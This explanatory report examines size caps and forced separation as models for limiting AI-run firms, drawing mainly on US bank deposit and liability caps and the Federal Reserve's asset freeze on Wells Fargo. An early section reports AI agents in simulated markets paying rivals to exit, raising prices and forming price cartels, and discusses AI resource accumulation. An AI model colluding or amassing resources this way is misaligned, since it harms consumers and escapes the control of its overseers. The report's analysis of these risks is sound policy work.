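# Size caps and forced separation of firms as models for limiting AI-run companies

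## What would it mean to cap an AI-run firm?

A cap on an AI-run firm is a legal limit on how much money, property, computing power or market share a business may hold when AI systems make its decisions. Some people who worry about AI systems that keep acquiring resources want an absolute limit, which would stop a firm from growing past a certain size however well it behaves. The United States has no such law, but it has tried comparable limits on firms run by people. Congress barred banks from buying other banks to grow beyond a set share of the nation's deposits, and for decades it kept commercial and investment banking apart. The Federal Reserve froze the size of Wells Fargo. Antitrust suits led to the breakup of Standard Oil and, seventy years later, of AT&T. These cases are the best evidence available on how size limits work, how firms get around them and how long they last.

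### AI-run firms and AI developers

An AI-run firm is a legal entity in which AI systems make most of the business decisions, whoever owns it. An AI developer is a human-run company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds and sells AI models. The two are easy to confuse because developers' models manage AI-run firms, but a cap on Anthropic would not limit a shop managed by an Anthropic model, or vice versa.

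An AI agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, leased the shop for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access to turn it into a profitable store. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours and hired the staff.

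People kept more control than that list suggests. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer. When one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings for months but took no contractual action, having lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A clerk at the store told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune. He described the lab's businesses as having no human decision-makers at all (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

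Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, instead bought three small digital businesses for its network of agents to run. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. By Skyfall's own figures, one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue since the purchase, another is still 3 percent below where it started, and the third is too new to judge.

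Whether either case meets the definition depends on how much weight one gives to human approval. If a person signs off on every decision and never refuses, the AI system is making the decisions for the purposes of a cap. A statute that treated the signature as proof of human control would encourage firms to hire someone just to sign. At the other extreme are firms with no managerial discretion at all. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that no corporation today is run this way, but argues that simple businesses could be. His example is a newsletter that automatically gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects the payments, and would continue as before if the record of its owner were lost. That possibility is the reason to define an AI-run firm by who makes its decisions rather than by who owns it. Some legal scholars would go further and give such firms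 their own registered form, the algorithmic corporation.

For now these businesses are tiny, and most of them lose money. By September 2026 Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a contest in which AI systems devise their own businesses and compete for profit. In early December all fifteen businesses it displayed were running at a loss, and together they had made twelve sales.

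Simpler operations have improved quickly, though. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the agents running the lab's seven vending machines had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. Four months later Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the shops that the two companies ran together in Anthropic's offices, showed that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The agent still had to check with a person before every purchase, and the operation "still needed a great deal of human support." Petersson estimates, according to Lichtenberg, that AI could replace the people running a vending company today and those running something like Walmart in perhaps two years. He builds such agents for a living, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that it offers for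 running any company. No AI-run firm operating today is anywhere near large enough to need a cap, so a cap would be a rule for firms that might develop later.

### Why anyone would want a limit

The argument for a cap begins with the point that money and computing power help with almost any goal. A system told to cure a disease, win a lawsuit or sell candles will usually do better with a larger budget and more machines, so systems with very different goals are likely to seek both. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. It applies even to a system that is not greedy or malicious, as long as more resources keep helping it reach its goal.

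Critics answer that some goals can be met at a small scale, such as running one shop and covering its rent. Defenders reply that even then, a larger reserve makes failure less likely. How far a system would go to build that reserve depends on how it weighs a small gain in safety against the cost and risk of getting it, which cannot be determined from the argument alone.

Andon Labs has looked for the behavior directly. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, by the Japanese news writer technews (2026), the lab runs businesses to learn when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world by themselves, because a system with bad aims could use its earnings to pursue them. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs observed that "accumulating power is often useful for successfully growing a business" and that its agents sought power only to that extent. They tried to enter new markets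 and win customers, but none tried to collect sensitive information from customers or refused to be shut down.

This is only mildly reassuring. An agent running a vending machine has little to seize, and the models of 2025 were so eager to please that they struggled to keep what they had. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Later models have bargained harder. *The theory and practice of AI companies*, a Blockworks newsletter, describes simulated markets in which one model paid competitors to leave and then raised its prices, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, formed price cartels.

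The other half of the argument is about competition, and it holds even if most AI agents have modest aims. Suppose two AI-run firms start with the same capital and each earns 20 percent a year on it. The first pays half its profit to its owner and grows by 10 percent a year, while the second reinvests everything and grows by 20 percent. After twenty years the first is nearly seven times its original size (1.10²⁰ ≈ 6.7) and the second is thirty-eight times its original size (1.20²⁰ ≈ 38.3), so the second has 85 percent of their combined capital. With many firms, most AI-controlled capital likewise ends up with whichever agents are disposed to keep reinvesting, even if nobody intends this and regardless of what the average agent was like at the start.

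The weak point in this calculation is the constant 20 percent, because human firms rarely keep up their returns as they grow. Economists have long asked why one big firm does not end up producing everything, if large firms can earn monopoly profits. The standard answer, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces to the economists Austin Robinson and Ronald Coase in the 1930s, is that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. People pass on information slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most of them would also rather not work, so a firm has to pay for supervision and incentives, and a large firm has to supervise its supervisors too.

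Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a designer can in principle build them without any inclination to shirk. They add two reasons why AI-run production might favor large firms. The first has to do with scale. Agents generate training data as they work, the data improves their performance, and the firm can copy each improvement to all its other agents at once, so costs may keep falling where a human workforce would have learned all it could. The second concerns the range of industries one firm can manage. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as the cost of keeping unrelated capabilities under one roof falls and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. (The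 survey also covers a starker model of selection, by Ely and Szentes, in which self-copying machines eventually crowd out production for people.)

All of this is theory, and it assumes that AI agents coordinate better than people. The evidence so far is mixed. Stanciuc reports that two agents at one of Skyfall's businesses passed a routine website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to carry it out. Skyfall's system responded by adding a coordinating agent to settle disputes, in effect a layer of management. Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent an AI chief executive to impose discipline, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this partly to the two agents running on the same model and having the same blind spots. AI-run firms may therefore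 have bureaucratic costs of their own. They will also face limits unrelated to organization, such as running out of customers.

Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not hurt consumers. Neither point matters to advocates of a cap, because they object to the control of large resources by systems that people cannot reliably direct. Their objection would apply equally to an AI-run firm that treated its customers well and charged them less than any other firm.

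### Hard caps and the alternatives

American law has four main tools for limiting a firm's size or reach, and only one of them is a cap.

- A hard cap is a fixed numerical limit on size that applies whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. Since 1994, for example, a federal statute has barred most purchases of a bank in another state that would leave the buyer with more than 10 percent of the nation's insured deposits.
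- Structural separation is a rule that two lines of business may not be under common ownership. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred commercial banks from affiliating with firms whose main business was underwriting securities.
- Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of part of a firm, as when the Supreme Court in 1911 made Standard Oil of New Jersey give up its subsidiaries.
- A conduct remedy is an order that tells a firm how to behave but leaves it whole. A 2002 judgment forbade Microsoft to retaliate against computer makers that shipped rival software.

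Each has a counterpart for AI-run firms. A hard cap might limit the assets or computing power that one firm may control. Structural separation might forbid an AI developer from owning businesses that its models manage, and divestiture could break up a firm that had grown too large. A conduct remedy might require a person to approve every purchase above a certain sum, much as Anthropic did with its AI shopkeeper.

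A hard cap is attractive because it is simple for a regulator to enforce. Under a conduct remedy, someone has to watch what the firm does and judge whether it complies, which is hard when, as Hadfield and Koh point out, even the people who build AI agents cannot be sure what those agents are optimizing. A cap only requires measuring the firm's size, but the measurement has to be accurate and cover everything the firm controls, including what it holds through other companies.

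US antitrust law has no general hard cap. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offense to monopolize a market, and courts have read this to require improper conduct as well as monopoly power. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel, holding that mere size is no offense. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government stop a merger that may substantially lessen competition, but it does not let the government stop a firm from growing by winning customers and reinvesting profits.

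The simulated agents fixed prices and paid rivals to leave the market, which antitrust law already forbids human-run firms to do. A court would have to decide who is legally responsible if an agent did the same in a real market. An AI-run firm that only sold good products and reinvested every dollar would break no antitrust rule at any size, and according to the argument from competition, this kind of firm will come to dominate. Congress would have to pass a separate statute to cap its size, as it did for bank deposits.

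Anyone drafting that statute would want to know how Congress, a court or a regulator set the limit in each American precedent, and why they chose that number or drew the line there. They would also want to know who enforced the limit, what information the enforcers had, and how firms evaded it. If the limit has ended, they would want to know whether it ended through repeal, reinterpretation, a court order, or a regulator's decision that the firm had done enough.

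## How does the 10 percent limit on US bank deposits work, and what has it stopped?

The cap on bank deposits comes from the Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994, which Congress passed to help banks expand. Before the act, a company that owned banks could buy one in another state only if that state agreed. The act took most of that power away from the states, so companies could buy banks across the country. Congress added a limit of 10 percent of the nation's deposits to keep any one company from buying too much of the industry.

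### What the 1994 act forbids

A bank needs a federal regulator's approval to buy or merge with another bank. The act, as quoted in ILSR's *Market Share Cap*, bars the regulator from approving a merger across state lines if the resulting bank would control more than 10 percent of all deposits at insured institutions in the United States. ILSR is the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Insured institutions are the banks and savings institutions whose deposits the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures. A similar limit applies when a holding company, a company that owns banks, buys a bank in another state.

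The resulting bank's total includes the deposits of all its insured affiliates. Without this aggregation rule, which counts entities under common control as one, a company could stay below the limit by spreading its deposits over several banks. Bank of America owned eight insured institutions in 2008.

Congress set the cap as a concentration limit, a share of an industry total rather than a sum of money. A bank with 9 percent of deposits can double in size without getting closer to the limit if the industry doubles too. That makes sense in a law about competition, but a similar cap on an AI-run firm would not address concerns about the total resources it controls, because in a fast-growing sector the size the cap allowed would grow just as fast.

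The limit is easy to enforce. The buyer has to apply for approval anyway, insured institutions already report their deposits, and the regulator only has to divide one number by another. Nobody has to prove that the merger would raise prices or hurt customers. But regulators apply the test only when a bank asks to buy another.

Organic growth, which means winning customers and reinvesting profits instead of buying other firms, needs no such approval. A bank can grow this way from 9 percent of deposits to 15 percent and keep all of them. It loses only the ability to buy healthy banks in other states. Because Riegle-Neal is a hard cap on only one way of growing, a rule copied from it would not slow an AI-run firm that grew by reinvesting its profits.

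Katie Cox, who oversaw bank mergers at the Federal Reserve for more than twenty years, calls the 10 percent figure arbitrary. There was "no empirical work done to justify it," she said in an interview reported in Kirkel's *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023). She said that no bank was approaching 5 percent in 1994 and that Congress thought 10 was generous. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, defends the cap but offers no threshold of his own. He told Kirkel that 10 percent is already very high and that he did not know what a bank with 15 percent could do that a bank with 10 percent could not. His argument is a reason not to raise the cap, but it does not show that banks become dangerous at 10 percent.

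A limit set at twice the size of the largest firm is easy to enact because no firm has to sell anything or cancel a deal. Capping AI-run firms while they are still tiny would be easy for the same reason, but legislators would have just as little data on the size at which a firm becomes dangerous.

### How the states dropped their own caps

The 1994 act also barred banks from using mergers to exceed 30 percent of a state's deposits, but each state could raise, lower or abolish that limit. ILSR compared the state caps of 1998 with those of 2008, using data from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. In 1998 only Michigan and Utah had no cap. Over the next ten years seventeen more states and the District of Columbia abolished theirs, and seven states raised theirs. Alaska went from 30 percent to 50 percent, and Oklahoma from 12.25 percent to 20 percent. Only Kentucky and New Mexico lowered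 theirs.

The states that repealed their caps included New York, North Carolina and California, the home states of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. According to ILSR, bank lobbyists often asked for the repeals, and many of the bills passed without mention in the local press. ILSR opposes large banks and may be quick to see lobbying, but the number of repeals is not in dispute. Congress did not change the national limit over the same decade. The state caps may have been easier to remove because a bank could lobby one legislature at a time, and few voters knew that the caps existed.

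### How Bank of America got past 10 percent

Bank of America was the first to reach the national limit. It bought FleetBoston, a large New England bank, in 2004, then the credit card lender MBNA, and then LaSalle, a Chicago bank, in 2007. By law, the Federal Reserve could approve the LaSalle purchase only if the combined company would hold no more than 10 percent of US deposits. By the end of that year Bank of America held $711.7 billion, or 10.04 percent, so it could not buy even a small bank outside its home state.

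In January 2008, Bank of America agreed to buy Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, which had $61.7 billion in deposits. About 770 people and organizations commented on the deal, and many argued that it would break the 10 percent limit, but the Federal Reserve approved it. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association and Other Nonbanking Activities* (2008) explains in a footnote that the cap applied to the purchase of a "bank," which the governing statute defined to exclude federal savings associations. Countrywide held its deposits in a federal savings bank, which is one of these associations and traditionally specialized in home loans. The cap therefore did not apply, and Bank of America's share of US deposits rose to 10.91 percent.

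Countrywide had a national bank charter from 2001 until March 2007, when it switched to a savings charter, according to *Conditional Approval #900* (2009) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. If it had kept the national charter, the Federal Reserve would have had to refuse the purchase. Countrywide switched ten months before it agreed to the sale, so the deposit cap is unlikely to have been the reason.

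Bank of America took a more deliberate step in 2009, when it sought to merge Countrywide's savings bank into its main national bank. The OCC let Countrywide convert back into a national bank, which existed for only a moment before the merger. The deal then became an interstate merger of two national banks that together held more than 10 percent of deposits. But Riegle-Neal exempts mergers between banks that already have the same owner, so the limit did not apply to this step either. Bank of America's main bank thus ended up with deposits that the company could not have acquired by buying a national bank. The OCC was following an established practice, since it had approved similar conversions before mergers at Citibank in 2006 and Capital One in 2007.

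Bank of America used the same gap again during the financial crisis, when it agreed to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Merrill kept its $77.8 billion of deposits in a savings bank and in a Utah industrial loan company, a type of state-chartered lender that the statute also excluded from its definition of a bank. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in November 2008. Its *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* (2009) put Bank of America's share of US deposits at 10.8 percent before the deal and 11.9 percent after.

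In the two deals together, Bank of America bought almost $140 billion of deposits while it was already over the limit. Both approvals warned that the aggregation rule would count the new deposits in any later application to buy a bank. The weak point was the definition of a bank, which depended on the firm's charter and not on what it did with its customers' money. A cap that covered only firms registered as algorithmic corporations would have the same weakness, because an AI-run firm could choose a different legal form.

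The Countrywide case also exposed a problem with measuring deposits by location. Countrywide recorded about $60.2 billion of deposits at a branch in Fort Worth, Texas, that had a single teller window. It had moved them there from Virginia in 2005 to pay lower state taxes. On paper it had 73 percent of the Fort Worth market, but less than $281 million of the money belonged to customers with addresses in the area. When the Federal Reserve assessed local competition, it concluded that the raw figures greatly overstated Countrywide's presence. The move didn't change the national total, but it could have greatly affected a limit applied state by state.

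### The second limit, on liabilities

Congress closed the savings bank gap in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 623 extended the deposit cap to interstate purchases of savings associations and industrial loan companies. Section 622 added a separate limit on liabilities, roughly what a company owes to others. A bank's liabilities include its deposits and its debts to bondholders and other lenders, which can be large and aren't counted under the deposit cap.

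Under *section 1852* of the U.S. Code, a financial company may not merge with or take control of another company if its liabilities afterward would exceed 10 percent of the liabilities of all financial companies. The rule covers banks, companies that own banks, and other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. It applies to the purchase of any company, such as a brokerage, whether or not the deal crosses a state line. This rule also does not limit organic growth.

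The statute does not take liabilities from the balance sheet. For a typical US banking company, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Multiply each asset by a risk weight. US government bonds have a weight of zero, many home mortgages 50 percent and most business loans 100 percent.
2. Add up the results to get the company's risk-weighted assets, then add back certain holdings that the capital rules deduct elsewhere.
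3. Subtract the company's regulatory capital, which is mainly the money that shareholders have put in or left in the business and that can absorb losses.

This figure can differ greatly from what the company owes. Suppose a bank collects on $200 billion of business loans and puts the money into government bonds. Its debts have not changed, but its liabilities under section 622 fall by $200 billion because the bonds have a risk weight of zero. The figure is closer to an estimate of how much risk a bank takes with borrowed money than to a measure of its size.

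Each year the Federal Reserve adds up the liabilities of the whole financial sector. The statute refers to the end of the previous year, but the Federal Reserve averages the two previous year-ends to smooth out sudden changes, according to its *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2024). Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), a listing of the official announcement, gives the total for July 2026 to June 2027 as $23,847,731,488,000, which makes the 10 percent limit about $2.38 trillion. The total two years earlier was $23.638 trillion, so the limit has risen by only about $21 billion. PRIA's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026), a summary of the same notice for consumers, wrongly says that companies may not "merge or grow" past the limit, which applies only to mergers and acquisitions.

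A hypothetical merger shows how the two tests work together. Suppose the nation's deposits total $20 trillion and a large bank wants to buy a healthy mid-sized bank in another state. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the example ignores how the buyer pays and any capital adjustments.

| | Buyer | Target | Combined | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,600 | 500 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
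| Risk-weighted assets | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | none |
| Regulatory capital | 200 | 60 | 260 | none |
| Liabilities under section 622 | 1,300 | 440 | 1,740 | 2,385 |

The combined bank would have 10.5 percent of deposits and 7.3 percent of financial sector liabilities. It would pass the liabilities test easily but fail the deposit test, so the regulator would have to refuse the deal. An investment bank that raised most of its money by borrowing could pass the deposit test but fail the liabilities test.

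The buyer could still meet the limit by paying less interest on some accounts and letting $100 billion of deposits move to competitors. The combined bank would then have exactly 10 percent, and the law forbids only more than that. After the merger, it could raise its rates and regain the deposits, because nobody has to approve organic growth.

### First Republic and the exception for failing banks

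Regulators can waive both limits for a failing bank or for a deal in which the FDIC provides assistance. The Federal Reserve can also waive the liabilities limit for very small deals. The waiver for failing banks exists because a bank often fails on a Friday, and the FDIC wants a new owner in charge by Monday morning so that customers do not panic. Without the waiver, the limits could exclude the largest banks, which may be the buyers with the most money.

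The exception matters more because of a second rule, which requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in whichever way costs its insurance fund the least. That usually means accepting the highest bid. In a debate in the Congressional Record (2026), French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said Congress adopted the rule because the government had kept some insolvent banks open during the bank failures of the 1980s and lost more money as a result. Hill considers the rule good policy in principle, but he said the largest banks can now always bid a dollar more than anyone else.

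JPMorgan Chase relied on the exception for failed banks when it bought First Republic, a California bank, on May 1, 2023. At the end of March, it held 11.81 percent of the nation's deposits, according to FDIC figures reported by Kirkel, so it could not have bought a healthy bank in another state. Bank of America held 11 percent, and Wells Fargo, whose total assets the Federal Reserve had separately capped, held 8.02 percent. Kirkel attributed JPMorgan's position above the limit to organic growth, although JPMorgan had also bought Washington Mutual, a large savings institution, when it failed in 2008.

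Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House that JPMorgan received nearly $230 billion of First Republic's assets and $103 billion of its deposits, and that the FDIC agreed to absorb 80 percent of credit losses. JPMorgan soon announced that it would close a quarter of First Republic's 84 branches, and about 1,000 employees lost their jobs. Lynch was arguing for a bill to restrict such deals and chose facts that supported it. He did not give the most important figure, which is what the FDIC would have lost by choosing another bidder. Several mid-sized banks had tried to buy First Republic. Phillips told Kirkel that, as he understood it, the second-best bid was not much worse than JPMorgan's, but the FDIC could not consider how large JPMorgan would become.

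Although the largest banks may not buy a healthy competitor, the exception lets them buy a failed one, and they are well placed to outbid everyone else for it. Thomas Hoenig, a former vice-chair of the FDIC, warned that the industry will become still more concentrated if more regional banks fail and only the largest banks can buy them. A financial crisis would then help those banks grow when people are most worried about their size.

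### The 2026 bill

Members of both parties have tried to narrow the exception. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee adopted an amendment by JD Vance, then a Republican senator, that would have let a bank over the limit buy a failed bank only if it was the sole bidder. The bill containing the amendment did not become law. Lynch introduced a similar measure, the Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act, in December 2025. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 51 to 0, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act*. The full House passed it on July 14, 2026, but the Senate must also pass it before it can become law.

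Under the text in the Congressional Record, a regulator could waive either limit for a failing bank only if it had clear and convincing evidence that the deal was necessary to prevent serious economic disruption or a threat to financial stability. The FDIC must also have received no qualified bid from a company that the limit allowed to make the deal. A bid would qualify if the bidder was well managed and if both the bidder and the combined bank had enough capital. The regulator and the FDIC would have to explain any waiver to Congress within 30 days and publish the explanation.

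The bill also changes the least-cost rule, because the new conditions would make little difference if that rule stayed the same. The FDIC would have to disregard any bid that would break one of the limits when it worked out which solution was cheapest. If this had been law in 2023 and one of the mid-sized bidders for First Republic had qualified, the FDIC would have had to turn JPMorgan down even if JPMorgan had offered more. The insurance fund would have paid the difference. Banks finance that fund, so in effect they would pay a little more after each failure to keep the largest banks from growing.

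If no smaller bank made a qualified bid, one of the largest banks could still buy the failed bank. This is most likely when the failed bank is very large or many banks are in trouble at once, which is also when the largest banks have the most to gain.

### Whether the cap has helped competition

The cap seems to have kept the two largest banks from buying healthy competitors. Bank of America has bought no other American bank since the Merrill deal, and JPMorgan's one large bank purchase since 2008 was First Republic, which had failed. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the cap, since banks rarely propose a merger they know a regulator must refuse. Regulators might also have blocked such deals on other grounds.

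The cap has not prevented the industry from becoming concentrated. Lynch told the House that the number of commercial banks has fallen by about half since 1994, and Hoenig said in 2023 that the 20 largest banks held about 70 percent of deposits. In January 2026 JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together controlled more than 30 percent of household deposits, according to *JPMorgan and BofA Need to Make Room at Top Table* (Davies, 2026). The legal cap counts all deposits, including those of businesses, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 shares. Riegle-Neal itself made many of the mergers possible, so the cap should be judged against the same law without it. Without the cap, JPMorgan or Bank of America might well have bought several large regional banks.

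Supporters want to keep the limit and narrow its exceptions. Alexa Philo, a former bank examiner now at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, told Kirkel that the country needs more small banks and fewer giant ones. Vance feared that the country would otherwise end up with three or four massive banks and no small or regional ones.

Critics think that limits on mergers protect the giants. Davies, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that the United States has three huge banks and many much smaller ones, and that more mergers among the smaller ones are overdue. The consulting firm Federal Financial Analytics makes a similar case in *Bank Mergers, Bank Survival, Market Concentration, Economic Opportunity, and Financial Stability* (2024). It points out that investors started only four new insured banks in 2023, with average assets of $76.2 million, while the largest bank had more than $4.1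 trillion. On this view, only mergers can produce a serious challenger. PNC, a large regional bank with an interest in being allowed to merge, paid for the study.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 10 percent cap. Wells Fargo, the third-largest holder of deposits in 2023, had 8.02 percent. Two banks with 4 percent each could merge and stay well under the limit. Federal Financial Analytics mainly objects to the case-by-case review, in which regulators can delay or refuse a merger of any size.

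The critics are right about banks closer to the top. On the 2023 figures, if Wells Fargo had tried to buy a bank with 2.5 percent of deposits, the regulator would have had to refuse because the combined bank would have held 10.52 percent, even though JPMorgan and Bank of America each already held more than that. A challenger can use mergers to reach 10 percent, but after that it has to grow organically to catch competitors that kept everything they gained through organic growth and exempt purchases. Keith Noreika, a former acting head of the OCC, wants the cap updated, but he told Kirkel that executives of the largest banks had not lobbied to raise it. They may have thought lobbying was hopeless, or they may have accepted a limit that let them keep growing and made it harder for other banks to catch up.

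## What happened when the Federal Reserve froze Wells Fargo's size?

From February 2018 to June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017, whether by buying other banks or by winning customers. The freeze would last until the bank fixed the management failures behind a series of scandals. The 10 percent limits on deposits and liabilities do not restrict organic growth, so this freeze is the closest American precedent for an absolute limit on a firm's size. But it was not quite a hard cap, because the Federal Reserve imposed it as a penalty for misconduct and listed what the bank had to do to end it.

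### The fake accounts and the 2018 order

Managers in Wells Fargo's branch network set sales goals that their staff could not meet honestly. According to charges the OCC later brought against former executives, managers checked on employees daily or even hourly. Employees opened accounts and moved money without customers' consent, or misled customers into consenting. This went on for at least 14 years. By the time the public found out in 2016, staff had opened millions of unauthorized accounts.

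More problems then surfaced in the bank's mortgage and car loan businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blamed a strategy that had put growth ahead of controlling risk. Levitt (2025) reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that some of the bank's top executives flew to Washington to argue against a cap. They failed, and the Federal Reserve announced the order imposing the cap on February 2, 2018, Janet Yellen's last day as its chair. The Federal Reserve made every director sign the order, and the bank was to replace four of them by the end of the year.

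The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets at the level the bank had reported for December 31, 2017. Consolidated assets include those of every subsidiary, whatever its charter, so the order did not have the gap that let Bank of America buy Countrywide.

The bank could exceed the limit temporarily. At the end of each quarter, starting in June 2018, the mean of its average assets for that quarter and the previous one could not exceed the limit. If the bank averaged $1.90 trillion in the spring, it could average about $2.00 trillion over the summer, but it would have to return to $1.90 trillion in the autumn. Averaging let the bank absorb a sudden inflow of deposits, but prevented it from passing the test by shedding assets for a few days around the reporting date.

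To end the freeze, Wells Fargo had to write two plans, one to strengthen oversight by its directors and one to improve control of compliance and operational risks. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, the bank had to carry them out, and an outside reviewer had to check the results to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. The order required that review by September 30, 2018.

None of these conditions concerned the bank's size. The Federal Reserve set the cap at Wells Fargo's existing size, $1.95 trillion, so the bank did not have to sell anything. It did not argue that a bank becomes dangerous at that size. In effect, the order was a conduct remedy, and the cap was meant to make the bank comply.

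### How the bank stayed under the limit

Wells Fargo first cut back on the customers it could most easily do without. It pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net. It also planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for its main businesses. By the end of the year, its assets were down to $1.895 trillion, 3 percent below the limit.

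The cap counted a dollar of cash the same as a dollar of business loans, so the bank had a reason to drop the assets that earned least. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* describes how the bank shed spare cash and expanded its reverse repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. Safe assets tend to earn the least, so a limit on total size can push a bank toward riskier ones. Early signs of this appeared during 2018, when risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of the bank's total assets while other large US banks became less risky, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. But the shift was small, and Wells Fargo lagged behind its peers on this measure over the whole seven years.

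The cap did not limit Wells Fargo's fee income. A bank can earn money without keeping much on its own balance sheet by advising on mergers, managing clients' investments, or making loans and selling them to investors. Christopher Marinac, an analyst at the investment bank Janney Montgomery Scott, said the cap had forced Wells Fargo to be "creative in how it made money," according to *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025). He expected the bank to make more commercial and home equity loans once the cap was gone, and to keep them instead of having to sell them. A cap on an AI-run firm's assets would similarly not count money the firm managed for other people.

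The cap hurt most in 2020, when government support during the pandemic swelled the balance sheets of other banks. Wells Fargo's executives held daily online "war rooms" to keep the bank within the limit, and the bank turned away some deposits. In the second quarter, its income from interest fell by 18 percent. The chief financial officer estimated that the damage might have been half as bad if the bank had been able to grow.

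The cap also limited the government's emergency lending. Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program to back bank loans to small businesses. On April 5, Wells Fargo said that it could lend only $10 billion under the program because of the cap. Three days later, the Federal Reserve agreed to exclude these loans from the cap, along with loans under one of its own programs. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) required the bank to give its processing fees from the excluded loans to the Treasury or to a nonprofit that supports small businesses, so it could not profit from the exemption.

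Levitt reports that when the program's first $349 billion ran out days later, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans. That is about 1 percent of what it could have lent without any exemption, so the cap was probably not the main cause of the delay. Still, the episode shows an advantage of letting a regulator set a cap, since a regulator can change it in three days. If Congress had set the cap by statute, it would have had to pass another statute to change it.

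At other times the cap made little difference. In the cap's sixth year, chief executive Charlie Scharf said that it was "not a material limitation" then because of the trends in deposits and loan demand, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. He expected the cap to become a material limitation again, and within months he told investors that the bank could do more corporate lending and trading without it.

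### What the cap cost, and who gained

Wells Fargo first estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). Its executives expected to be free of the cap within about a year. Bloomberg later calculated that, by August 2020, the bank would have earned about $4 billion more if its assets had grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors', as InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reported. Levitt used a similar method and put the figure at more than $36 billion by February 2025.

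The cost rose so much partly because the limit was a fixed sum of money rather than a share of the industry. Consumer prices rose by about 30 percent while it was in force, so the bank's permitted size shrank by almost a quarter in real terms. A fixed-sum limit on AI-run firms would tighten in the same way unless lawmakers adjusted it for inflation.

The true cost could be higher or lower than $36 billion. That estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would have kept pace with other banks, although the scandals alone might have driven customers away. Its decline in mortgages began before the cap. Inman's *Wells Fargo Free To Grow Again After Fed Lifts $1.95T Asset Cap* (2025) notes that Quicken Loans overtook it as the largest mortgage lender in 2017. On the other hand, the estimate, made in 2020, left out the billions that the bank was spending on reforms and any lasting loss of clients.

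Wells Fargo's competitors kept growing. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, the other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. JPMorgan added nearly $2 trillion, about as much as Wells Fargo's total assets.

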